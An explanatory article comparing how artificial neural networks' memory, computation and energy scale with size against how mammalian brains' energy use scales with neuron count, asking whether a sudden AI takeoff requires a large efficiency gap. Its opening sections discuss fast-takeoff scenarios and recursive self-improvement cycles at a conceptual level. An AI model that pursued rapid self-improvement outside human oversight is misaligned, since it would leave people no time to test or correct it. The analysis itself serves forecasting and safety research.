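# Neural networks and brains compared: resource scaling, learning efficiency, and whether a sudden AI takeoff needs a large efficiency gap

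## The question and the quantities it compares

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple arithmetic units pass numbers to one another through adjustable connections. The design is loosely based on the brain, and nearly all prominent AI systems now use it, including the language models behind chatbots. The memory and computation that an artificial network needs grow roughly in proportion to its size, and the energy that a mammal's brain needs grows roughly in proportion to its number of nerve cells.

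If AIs and brains both need about ten times the resources to become ten times larger, would an AI have to overcome some efficiency barrier before a sudden takeoff could happen? A sudden takeoff, also called a hard takeoff, a fast takeoff or "foom", is a rise from about human-level AI to far beyond it within days to months.

Forecasters care about the speed of an AI takeoff because a gradual one would leave people time to test AIs slightly below human level and to bring governments on board, while a sudden one would come with little warning. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out this contrast. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that brains are already efficient enough to leave little room for a sudden takeoff, but others rejected the inference from brain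 efficiency to takeoff speed.

### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when enough of them arrive close together, sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Spikes affect the next neuron through synapses, the contact points between cells. A brain learns largely by strengthening some synapses and weakening others.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, but that figure is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that a sample this small places the male average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study, which used the same counting technique on the brains of five elderly women, gives an average between 61 and 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. Synapses are far more numerous than neurons.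 *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* estimates that the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has about 16 billion neurons and about 100 trillion spines, the tiny bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit. This is about 6,000 spines per cortical neuron.

Raw neuron counts can mislead even when comparing two brains. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that plays a large part in controlling movement. The rest of the brain has only about 6 billion.

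Each unit in an artificial network multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and their count is the standard measure of its size. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*, Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anybody can download. Closed laboratories do not disclose the sizes of their leading models (Li 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*), so outsiders have to infer them.

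"Size" is ambiguous for many of the largest models because they are mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token (the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, on average somewhat less than an English word) through only a small part of the network. The parameters that work on a given token are called active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters in total but uses only some of them when running, according to The Decoder's 2025 article *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. Active parameters largely determine the amount of arithmetic per token, but total parameters are more closely related to knowledge of obscure facts. Li found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in such knowledge among mixture-of-experts models, compared with 41% for active parameters.

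Training sets a network's parameters. The network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over the training data, which for Qwen3-Max was 36 trillion tokens. Running the trained network, called inference, normally doesn't change the parameters. A brain doesn't have these separate phases and keeps learning while in use.

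### Why a parameter is not a synapse

Parameters and synapses both hold the adjustable strength of a connection, so people often compare their numbers. The human cortex has about 36 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters, but the comparison is inexact for several reasons.

One is how much each can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, some of them on random data. Random data contain no pattern to generalise from, so a model can only memorise them. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. The evidence for synapses comes from anatomy. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscopy of rat brain tissue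 to find cases where one neuron's output fibre made two or more synapses onto the same branch of another neuron. These synapses share the same history of activity, and a synapse's size tracks its strength, so the more closely their sizes match, the more distinct strengths a synapse can reliably hold. *Brain Efficiency* cites this line of work for a figure of around 5 bits, or about 32 distinguishable strengths.

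The two figures are similar, but one measures how much a trained network actually remembered and the other how finely a synapse's strength could in principle vary.

A count of synapses leaves out whatever computation a neuron performs in its dendrites, the branches that receive its input. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* describes how dendrites weaken signals according to where and when they arrive, and can produce local spikes of their own. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which artificial networks learned to reproduce the behaviour of detailed computer models of single cortical neurons. Networks with more layers did better, and the human neuron consistently needed a deeper network than the rat neuron. These results depend on how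 accurately the computer models represent living cells.

Brains and artificial networks also differ in their wider organisation. König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, list the main contrasts: neurons communicate in discrete spikes, whereas standard artificial units output continuous values; the cortex has many feedback connections; and chemical signals called neuromodulators alter how brain circuits work. Some differences favour the artificial network. An image-recognition network can apply the same few parameters at every position in a picture, and *Brain Efficiency* notes that a brain can hardly do this, because each synapse stays in one place. A ratio between parameters and synapses is therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

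### Units and scaling exponents

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "three orders of magnitude" means a thousand times. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on floating-point numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* credits a high-end chip of 2023 with 10^15 FLOP/s and guesses that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that year, took about 10^25 FLOP in total. At full speed, one such chip would take about 300 years to do that training, and 10,000 of them would take about 12 days.

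The rate for brains is only an estimate, since neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic. One method in Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Energy is measured in joules, and a watt is one joule per second. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts the brain's power at 15 to 25 watts. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 1.7 million joules a day, or roughly 400 food calories. Dividing a machine's FLOP/s by its watts gives FLOP/J, the number of operations it performs per joule.

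A scaling exponent describes how cost changes as a system grows. It is the *b* in

cost = *k* × size^*b*

where *k* is a constant that sets the general level of cost. If size grows tenfold, cost grows by a factor of 10^*b*. An exponent of 1 is linear. Below 1, each unit of size gets cheaper as the system grows, and above 1 it gets dearer.

| Exponent *b* | Total cost after tenfold growth | Total cost after thousandfold growth | Cost per unit of size after tenfold growth |
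|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 7 times | about 350 times | about 0.7 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | unchanged |
| 2 | 100 times | 1,000,000 times | 10 times |

The constant *k* matters as much as the exponent. Two systems can both have an exponent of 1 while one needs a million times more resources than the other at every size. So if networks and brains both scale linearly, that alone is not enough to determine which is more efficient, or how much either could still improve.

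### What "barrier" could mean

The simplest barrier to growth is a rising need for resources. If the exponent is well above 1, each equal increase in size takes more money and electricity than the last, and growth stops when either runs out. An exponent of 1 removes this barrier, although growth still takes resources. Even then, if a network ten times larger performs only slightly better, further gains in ability require steeply increasing resources.

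A barrier could instead be a limit on how much computation any machine can get from a joule, or how much any learner can learn from an hour of experience. The question is then whether evolution has already brought brains close to that limit, which is mainly what *Brain Efficiency* means by "efficient". If brains are six orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the practical limits allow, hardware could improve by about that much after matching the brain, which would take perhaps two decades at the pace of 2022. Most of the possible improvement will already have happened by the time machines match the brain if brains are near the limits.

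"Barrier" can also refer to a threshold in learning efficiency, meaning how little experience or computation a system needs to acquire a new ability. An AI that improves itself has to find a better design or learning method and then, according to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, run a new training cycle. If each cycle took years of computation, or yielded a smaller improvement than the one before, self-improvement would be very slow or eventually stop, however cheap the hardware. Above some level of learning efficiency, the cycles might become short and productive enough for each to speed up the next. Whether such a sharp threshold exists, and whether it has anything to do with the efficiency of brains, are separate questions.

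Evidence about one kind of barrier often tells us little about the others. For example, if larger brains use energy in proportion to their number of neurons, that is evidence against a barrier in biology from rising energy use per neuron. But it doesn't show how close brains are to a physical ceiling, because the same linear pattern could hold near the ceiling or a million times below it.

### Resources, hardware and software

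An AI can become more capable by using more resources, by getting more computation out of them, or by getting more ability out of the computation. As a rough identity,

capability = resources × hardware efficiency × software efficiency.

Hardware efficiency is computation per joule or per dollar. Software efficiency is capability per unit of computation, and it improves with better algorithms and better data. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* multiplies the resource by both efficiencies, once with energy as the resource and once with money, and takes the smaller result because whichever runs short first sets the limit. For energy, joules multiplied by FLOP per joule give FLOP, and FLOP multiplied by capability per FLOP give capability. An AI project with ten times the electricity, chips twice as efficient and algorithms five times as efficient would have a hundred times the capability,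 provided that money did not run short first.

No one can measure capability in units that would make this equation exact, so researchers often use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since some reference date. For example, ten times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute. Effective compute is still a measure of input, so it doesn't show how much more capable the resulting system is.

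The factors are also not fully independent, because progress in chips can lead to progress in software. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives the example of video games, where programmers used each new generation of hardware to run new algorithms, not just to run the old ones faster. Learning efficiency belongs mostly to software and has two parts: data efficiency, or learning from little experience, and compute efficiency, or learning with little calculation. A system can get by with less data by going over the same examples many times, but this takes more computation.

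### Three efficiency gaps

An efficiency gap is the ratio of two systems' efficiencies on a stated measure. The takeoff debate involves three such gaps: today's AI versus the brain, the brain versus the best attainable system, and today's AI versus the best attainable system.

On any single measure of efficiency, an AI's total room to improve is the gap between the AI and the brain multiplied by the gap between the brain and the best attainable machine. Suppose, for illustration, that a brain gets 100 times as much useful work from a joule as an AI does, and that the best attainable machine would get 10 times as much as the brain. The AI could then improve by a factor of 1,000. If no machine could be more efficient than a brain, the AI could still improve by a factor of 100. A claim that brains are efficient concerns only the second gap, so it doesn't establish how much an AI can improve.

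Whether brains or computers have the advantage depends on the measure. According to *Brain Efficiency*, neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second, so chips have about a million times the raw switching speed.

"Best attainable" also needs a definition. One candidate is the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information must dissipate, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The other candidate is the practical frontier, where no design can improve in one respect, such as energy use, without getting worse in another, such as size or speed. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses this standard in reply. It argues that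 a gain of six orders of magnitude would probably require a reversible computer, a hypothetical machine that avoids erasing information, and that such a machine would be bulkier, need exotic materials or be more vulnerable to errors. A brain can therefore be very far from the thermodynamic limit but close to the practical frontier.

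## Engineering accounts: how memory and computation grow with a network's size

A network's memory and computation grow in proportion to its size because a computer does the same small amount of work with every parameter. The simplest case is a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token. The computer stores each parameter once, and for every token it multiplies the parameter by one number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two FLOP, so a dense network with *N* parameters needs

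memory = bytes per parameter × *N*

computation per token ≈ 2*N* FLOP

Many networks use 2 bytes (16 bits) per parameter, so a network with a trillion (10^12) parameters takes up 2 terabytes. It needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, the GPU behind most of the measurements in this section, usually has 80 gigabytes of main memory, so 25 of them could just hold this network. A network ten times larger would fill 250 H100s and need ten times the FLOP per token. Memory and computation per token both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so both scaling exponents are 1.

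The memory rule gives 810 gigabytes for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. This is close to the 780-gigabyte minimum given in *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

### Training

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running. The network first makes its prediction, which costs the usual 2 FLOP per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the layers. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can carry on to the layer before. Each of these two calculations costs about as much as the prediction did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same breakdown: 2 FLOP for the multiplication and addition, times 3 for one forward pass and a backward pass that costs twice as much. Training on *D* tokens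 therefore takes about

6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

Training also needs more memory per parameter. In mixed precision, a common setup, the computer keeps a 2-byte copy of each parameter for the arithmetic and a 2-byte gradient, which records how the error would change if the parameter changed. It also keeps a more exact 4-byte copy of the parameter, because updates are often so small that rounding would erase them in the 2-byte copy. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, often stores two running averages of past gradients at 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, eight times what the network needs when it runs. A trillion parameters would take up 16 terabytes, the full memory of 200 H100s.

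The 16 bytes per parameter depend on the optimizer. For this reason, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) includes the choice of optimizer as an input to its tool for predicting a training run's speed and memory use. An optimizer with one running average instead of two would reduce the total to 12 bytes per parameter, but memory would still be proportional to *N*.

The computer must also store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. The memory this takes depends on how many tokens the computer processes at once. Developers can save some of that memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Recalculating all of them adds a second forward pass, which raises the arithmetic from 6*ND* to 8*ND* operations.

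### Why a tenfold larger network can cost a hundred times more to train

If developers trained every network on the same text, training cost would be linear in size too. But a larger network can make use of more text. Experiments at DeepMind in 2022 suggested that the best use of a given amount of training computation is about 20 tokens per parameter. Then *D* = 20*N*, and

training computation ≈ 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*².

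The exponent is now 2.

| Parameters | 10^11 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory to run, at 2 bytes each | 0.2 TB | 2 TB | 20 TB |
| Memory to train, at 16 bytes each | 1.6 TB | 16 TB | 160 TB |
| Computation per token when running | 2 × 10^11 FLOP | 2 × 10^12 FLOP | 2 × 10^13 FLOP |
| Training tokens | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Training computation | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP |

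*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, reports that its H100 chips averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s each during training. At that rate, the computation in the last row would take 100,000 H100s about 25 days for the trillion-parameter network and almost seven years for the ten-trillion-parameter network.

This is the steepest rise in the engineering accounts, and it comes from the extra text. Each training token still requires only ten times as much computation in a network ten times larger. A developer with a hundred times the computation can therefore train a network with ten times the parameters on ten times the text.

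Developers often depart from 20 tokens per parameter. Reflection, an American AI company, trained its first open-weight model, Beam, on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts network with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, so it was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, or 47 per parameter counting all parameters. One reason to train a small network for longer is that it is cheaper to run afterwards. A dense network takes 6*ND* operations to train and 2*N* operations per token to run, so running it uses more computation than training did once it has processed over three times as many tokens as it trained on. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save money overall by accepting a less efficient training run.

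### Long texts

The 2*N* rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier parts of a text. For each new token, attention compares that token with every token before it and blends in information from the best matches. The attention arithmetic per token therefore grows with the length of the text, and doubling the length quadruples the total.

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* formula for training adds a term for this. Write *L* for the number of layers, *w* for the network's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and *s* for the length of the text in tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the training cost per token at 6*N* + 12*Lws* FLOP. Running takes a third of that:

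computation per token ≈ 2*N* + 4*Lws* FLOP.

A standard layer has about 12*w*² parameters, so *N* is about 12*Lw*². The ratio of the attention term to the parameter term is then *s*/(6*w*), so attention takes as much arithmetic as all the parameters together when the text length *s* is six times the network's width *w*.

Attention also takes up memory. To avoid recalculating everything for each new token, the computer keeps a KV cache, which holds two lists of *w* numbers per layer for every earlier token. At 2 bytes per number, the cache grows by 4*Lw* bytes per token. It takes up as much memory as the parameters when the text reaches 6*w* tokens, the same length at which attention doubles the arithmetic per token. A network with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 has about 120 billion parameters, which take up 240 gigabytes. Each token adds 4 megabytes to its cache, so at 60,000 tokens, about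 the length of a short novel, the cache takes up another 240 gigabytes. At a million tokens, the most that Beam accepts, it would reach 4 terabytes. Designers therefore try to reduce how much attention stores and compares, for example by letting several parts of the mechanism share the same stored numbers.

None of this prevents networks from growing. Attention's share of the arithmetic, relative to the parameters, is *s*/6*w*, so it shrinks as width increases. A network with ten times the parameters and the same proportions is about 2.2 times as wide, which cuts that share by more than half for a text of the same length.

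In practice, models use more energy per token when they write longer texts. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the energy use of 46 models on the H100 and its successor, the B200. One was Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters. On a B200 serving 128 requests at once, it used 0.209 joules per token for conversational replies, which averaged 627 tokens, and 0.312 joules per token for problem solving, which averaged 7,035 tokens. The longer texts also took up so much memory that the GPU could serve at most 128 requests at a time instead of 512. When the GPU served as many requests as it could for each task, problem solving used 2.1 times as much energy per token as conversation.

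Niu and colleagues found a larger effect, roughly a threefold rise in energy per token when prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. Attention arithmetic can't explain most of this rise, because at 10,000 tokens it adds only about a fifth to that network's FLOP per token. They mainly attribute the rise to the computer having to process the whole prompt before it writes anything. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) separates the energy used to process the prompt from the energy used to write the answer, so that the two aren't confused. A longer answer spreads the energy used on the prompt over more tokens, so energy per token can fall even while the total for the request rises.

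### Mixture-of-experts networks

In a mixture-of-experts network, memory grows with the total number of parameters, while computation grows with the number used for each token, at about 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter. A routing step picks only a few of the sub-networks, or "experts", for each token, but the computer has to store them all because the next token may be routed to any of them.

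Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a recent example. When Mistral previewed it on 6 October 2026, its documentation listed 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). For the general release a month later, Mistral (2026) gives the same total but 52 billion active. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model needs 2.1 terabytes of memory, as much as a dense network with the same total, but only about 10^11 FLOP per token, one twentieth of what the dense network would need. Its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active (Mistral, 2025), so memory grew by 56% and computation per token by 27%.

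Training takes less computation for the same reason. Beam's first and longest training stage, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense network of Beam's total size would have taken about 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the same text.

Using experts saves arithmetic but adds communication, because the experts are usually on different GPUs and the numbers that represent each token must be sent to the right experts and back. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* estimates this traffic separately from the arithmetic, for every feasible way of dividing a network among a given set of GPUs. As the title suggests, the design that performs best per FLOP may not be the best for a real set of machines.

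### Moving data

An operation count leaves out the work of moving parameters to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A GPU stores the parameters in main memory and has to read them onto the chip each time it uses them. According to Olin-Ammentorp's *More than MACs* (2025), the H100 GPU reads up to 3.3 terabytes per second from main memory and has only 50 megabytes of fast cache on the chip. Nvidia gives the chip's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic as 989 trillion FLOP/s, so in the time it takes to read one byte, the chip could perform about 300 FLOP.

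Each 2-byte parameter is used for only two FLOP per token, or one per byte. An H100 that writes one text at a time can therefore use at most about 1/300 of its arithmetic capacity. For a dense network with 32 billion parameters, it would spend about 19 milliseconds per token reading parameters and, at peak speed, less than a tenth of a millisecond on arithmetic. The imbalance would be extreme for a network the size of a brain. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that one GPU from 2021 could do the network's arithmetic at the slow pace of neurons, but that storing the network would take about 1,000 of them.

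Operators get round this by batching, which means processing many requests together so that each parameter, once read, serves all of them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token for a batch of *b* requests with a simple formula:

*E*(*b*) ≈ (*mb* + *k*)/*b* = *m* + *k*/*b*

Here *k* is the energy each step uses, mostly to read the parameters, and *m* is the extra energy for each token. The value of *k* does not depend on how many requests share the step.

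The formula fits dense networks well. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the energy use of several networks on one H100. Qwen3-32B used 12.85 joules per token when it handled one request at a time and 0.30 joules when it handled 64. These two figures give *k* ≈ 12.7 joules and *m* ≈ 0.10 joules, which predict 0.90 joules per token for a batch of 16, close to the measured 0.88. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the predicted and measured values at that batch size were both 0.32 joules. Batching cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47 in the dense 16-bit networks, far more than any difference in size among them did.

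Networks too large for one GPU also have to send data between chips. Developers can split each layer across several GPUs, which then exchange results at every layer, or they can give each GPU a few whole layers and pass the results along a pipeline. When Niu and colleagues ran three very large models on 16 H100s, splitting every layer across all 16 used the least energy, because long pipelines left some GPUs idle. Adding GPUs can also reduce the energy used per token. In one case Chung and colleagues found, a single GPU loaded with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had enough memory left for only 64 requests at a time, while two GPUs could handle 2,048 and used less energy per token.

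For training, engineers summarise all these losses as model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as tokens per second times the FLOP required per token, divided by the hardware's peak FLOP/s. Recalculated intermediate results don't count because they don't advance the training. The 128 H100s in *Deep Ignorance* reached 56%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40% and warns that MFU falls as models grow because they need more GPUs. It puts the communication overhead at about 10 to 15% on 64 GPUs, and says that on 512 GPUs, assigning machines at random can make a job two to three times slower.

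So training often costs about twice what the operation count and the chip's peak speed would suggest. That alone changes only the constant *k* in the general cost formula. If utilization fell as networks grew, the exponent would change too, though not by much unless utilization fell very fast. For example, if utilization halved each time the network grew a hundredfold, the exponent for running costs would rise from 1 to about 1.15, and a thousandfold larger network would cost about 2,800 times as much to run instead of 1,000 times.

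### Smaller numbers

Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory and the data the chip has to read, and going to 4 halves them again.

Storing parameters in fewer bits saves less energy than memory. In tests by Niu and colleagues, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 used about 30% less energy per token with 8-bit parameters. In Verma's tests, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B, which needs a quarter of the memory for its parameters, used 36% less energy with one request at a time and 24% less with 64. Chung and colleagues found that at batch sizes of 8 to 16, 8-bit models used more energy than 16-bit models in all seven comparisons, typically 30% more. Converting between number formats adds work, and small batches give the GPU too little work to benefit from faster arithmetic. At batch sizes above 64, the 8-bit models used no more energy than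 the 16-bit models in any of the 12 comparisons, and typically used 11% less.

Rounding can also make a network less accurate. Verma compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 85.8% to 82.0%. On a general-knowledge test it fell by 1.3 percentage points, which is within the spread between repeated runs. This was one pair of models, so the loss may differ elsewhere. Moving from 16 bits to 4 is also a one-time saving. It cuts the memory needed by a network of any size by up to a factor of four, but leaves the exponent at 1. There may be little room to go below 4 bits if networks really do memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues found.

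### Energy per token against size

If energy use were proportional to the operation count, a dense network ten times larger would use ten times the energy per token. Some estimates assume this. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) models energy use as depending only on the number of parameters, and estimates 0.37 joules per output token for a network with 120 billion parameters. In measurements on real chips, energy per token rises more slowly with network size.

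| Comparison of dense networks | Growth in parameters | Growth in energy per token | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues: Llama 3, 1 to 70 billion | 70 times | 7.3 times | 0.47 |
| Verma: Qwen3, 8 to 32 billion, one request at a time | 4 times | 2.7 times | 0.73 |
| Verma: Qwen3, 8 to 32 billion, 64 requests at a time | 4 times | 3.0 times | 0.79 |

In Niu and colleagues' figures, energy per parameter fell by almost a factor of ten between the smallest model and the largest, so energy use grew more slowly than parameter count. They nevertheless describe their result as "super-linear" and attribute it to extra memory traffic in larger models.

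The likely explanation is that small networks waste much of a large GPU's capacity. An H100 draws power even when idle, about 69 watts in Verma's setup, and every step has some overhead that doesn't depend on network size. A network with a billion parameters incurs nearly all of this overhead but does little computation. The exponent moves towards 1 as the GPU gets busier, as the last two rows of the table show. The *m* in the batching formula, which excludes the shared overhead, is about 0.10 joules for Qwen3-32B and 0.027 for Qwen3-8B. That is a ratio of 3.7 for four times the parameters, although it could be anywhere from 3 to 5 because the published figures are rounded.

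Resource use per parameter therefore won't keep falling at the rate implied by an exponent of 0.47 as networks get much larger. These comparisons stop at 70 billion parameters, and the efficiency gains at the small end will end once the hardware is fully busy. Beyond that point, communication between chips pushes resource use per parameter up.

The linear estimate is most accurate when the hardware handles many requests at once. A network with 32 billion parameters would use 0.10 joules per token at the rate given in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*. Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B on a B200 with 512 requests at a time, and Verma measured 0.30 on an H100 with 64. With a single request, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 100.

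Operation counts predict energy use even less well for mixture-of-experts networks. Qwen 3 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but only 3 billion active, so it does about a tenth of the arithmetic of the dense 32B model. Chung and colleagues found that it used 3.56 times less energy per token when each model ran in its most efficient setup. In Verma's tests the advantage was never more than a factor of two, and the model used more energy per token than a dense model with 8 billion parameters at every batch size. The batching formula doesn't fit it either. The figures for batches of 1 and 64 predict 0.52 joules at a batch of 16, but the measured value is 0.66. This is probably because different requests use different experts, so the GPU reads more of the network as the batch grows and the shared energy *k* isn't fixed.

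A mixture-of-experts network's total number of parameters also affects its energy use per token, which lies between what its active parameters and its total parameters would suggest. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 235B-A22B uses more energy per token than the dense 32B model, even though it has fewer active parameters, because it has to be spread over more GPUs. It still uses far less than a dense network with 235 billion parameters would.

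### What an operation count leaves out

The counts and the measurements are both evidence against a sharp rise in the memory and computation needed to run a network as it grows. These needs rise roughly in proportion to the network's size, or more slowly in the range that researchers have measured, and the known complications would have to become much worse to change that. The computation needed for training rises with the square of size only when developers also increase the amount of training text.

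The energy a model uses per token is a poor predictor of the energy it uses per task, because tasks need different numbers of tokens. The models that Chung and colleagues tested used, on average, 25 times as much energy to answer a reasoning problem as to give a conversational reply. Qwen 3 32B used 2,192 joules for a reasoning problem and 95 joules for a conversational reply, with the same 32 billion parameters in both cases.

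An operation count also doesn't measure ability. Reflection claims in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that Beam reasons at the level of leading models with 3 to 4 times less computation than many models of its class. If this is right, networks of similar ability can differ severalfold in the computation they need, and you could not tell which network was more capable even from a perfect count of FLOP. Whether a tenfold larger network is worth a hundredfold more training computation depends on how much better it performs.

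## Comparative biology: what larger brains cost

Biologists can't count a brain's operations the way engineers count a network's, so they compare how much energy brains use. Brains get almost all of their energy from glucose, a sugar they break down using oxygen. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared whole brains' glucose and oxygen use with their number of neurons, using data from awake, resting animals of three rodent and three primate species.

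| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons | Neurons per mg | Glucose per gram (µmol/min) | Glucose per neuron (10^-9 µmol/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 | 71 million | 170,000 | 0.89 | 5.20 |
| Rat | 1.8 | 200 million | 111,000 | 0.68 | 6.10 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 | 472 million | 85,000 | 0.60 | 7.05 |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 73,000 | 0.36 | 4.93 |
| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 73,000 | 0.44 | 6.00 |
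| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 57,000 | 0.31 | 5.44 |

(A micromole, or µmol, of glucose weighs 0.18 milligrams.)

The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain, but glucose use per neuron is only about 40% higher in the species that uses the most than in the one that uses the least. Total glucose use grows almost linearly with the number of neurons, with an exponent of 0.99. The oxygen data cover only four of the species. Oxygen use per neuron varies more, by a factor of 1.8, but also shows no trend with brain size.

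Average glucose use across the six species is 5.79 × 10^-9 µmol per neuron per minute, or about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would use about 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. This is at the top of the usual range of 15 to 25 watts for the human brain, partly because human neurons use slightly less glucose than the six-species average and partly because the calculation uses the rounded food-label figure of 4 kilocalories per gram of glucose. With the measured human rate and the actual 3.7 kilocalories per gram, the result is 22 watts.

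### Counting neurons

Herculano-Houzel's laboratory counts neurons by dissolving preserved brain tissue with detergent, which leaves the cell nuclei intact. A dye that binds to DNA makes the nuclei glow under a microscope. Stirring spreads them evenly through the liquid, so researchers can count the nuclei in a few small samples and estimate the total. An antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, then shows what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

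The glucose measurements rely on a radioactive tracer that closely resembles glucose. Cells take up the tracer but can't finish breaking it down, so it builds up most where glucose use is highest. "Energy per neuron" is the total energy use of a brain or region divided by its number of neurons, so it includes the energy used by glia, the cells that support neurons.

The number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain, as Goriely showed, but human neurons would use about as much glucose as those of other mammals whether there were 61 billion or 99 billion of them. If the brain's total glucose use were unchanged, each neuron would use 7.7 × 10^-9 µmol a minute at the lower count, 9% more than a squirrel's, and 4.7 × 10^-9 µmol at the higher count, 4% less than a macaque's.

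A more serious weakness is that the sample includes only six mammal species, from two orders. The neuron counts and energy measurements also come from different individual animals. Because the species' brains differ so much in size, a straight line would fit the six points almost perfectly even if energy use per neuron differed somewhat between species. Eleven years later, *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* (Herculano-Houzel and Rothman, 2022) still listed only these six species as having suitable measurements of whole-brain energy use.

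Energy use per neuron also differs greatly between parts of the brain. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. A single average for the whole brain works because most mammals have similar proportions of cortical and cerebellar neurons.

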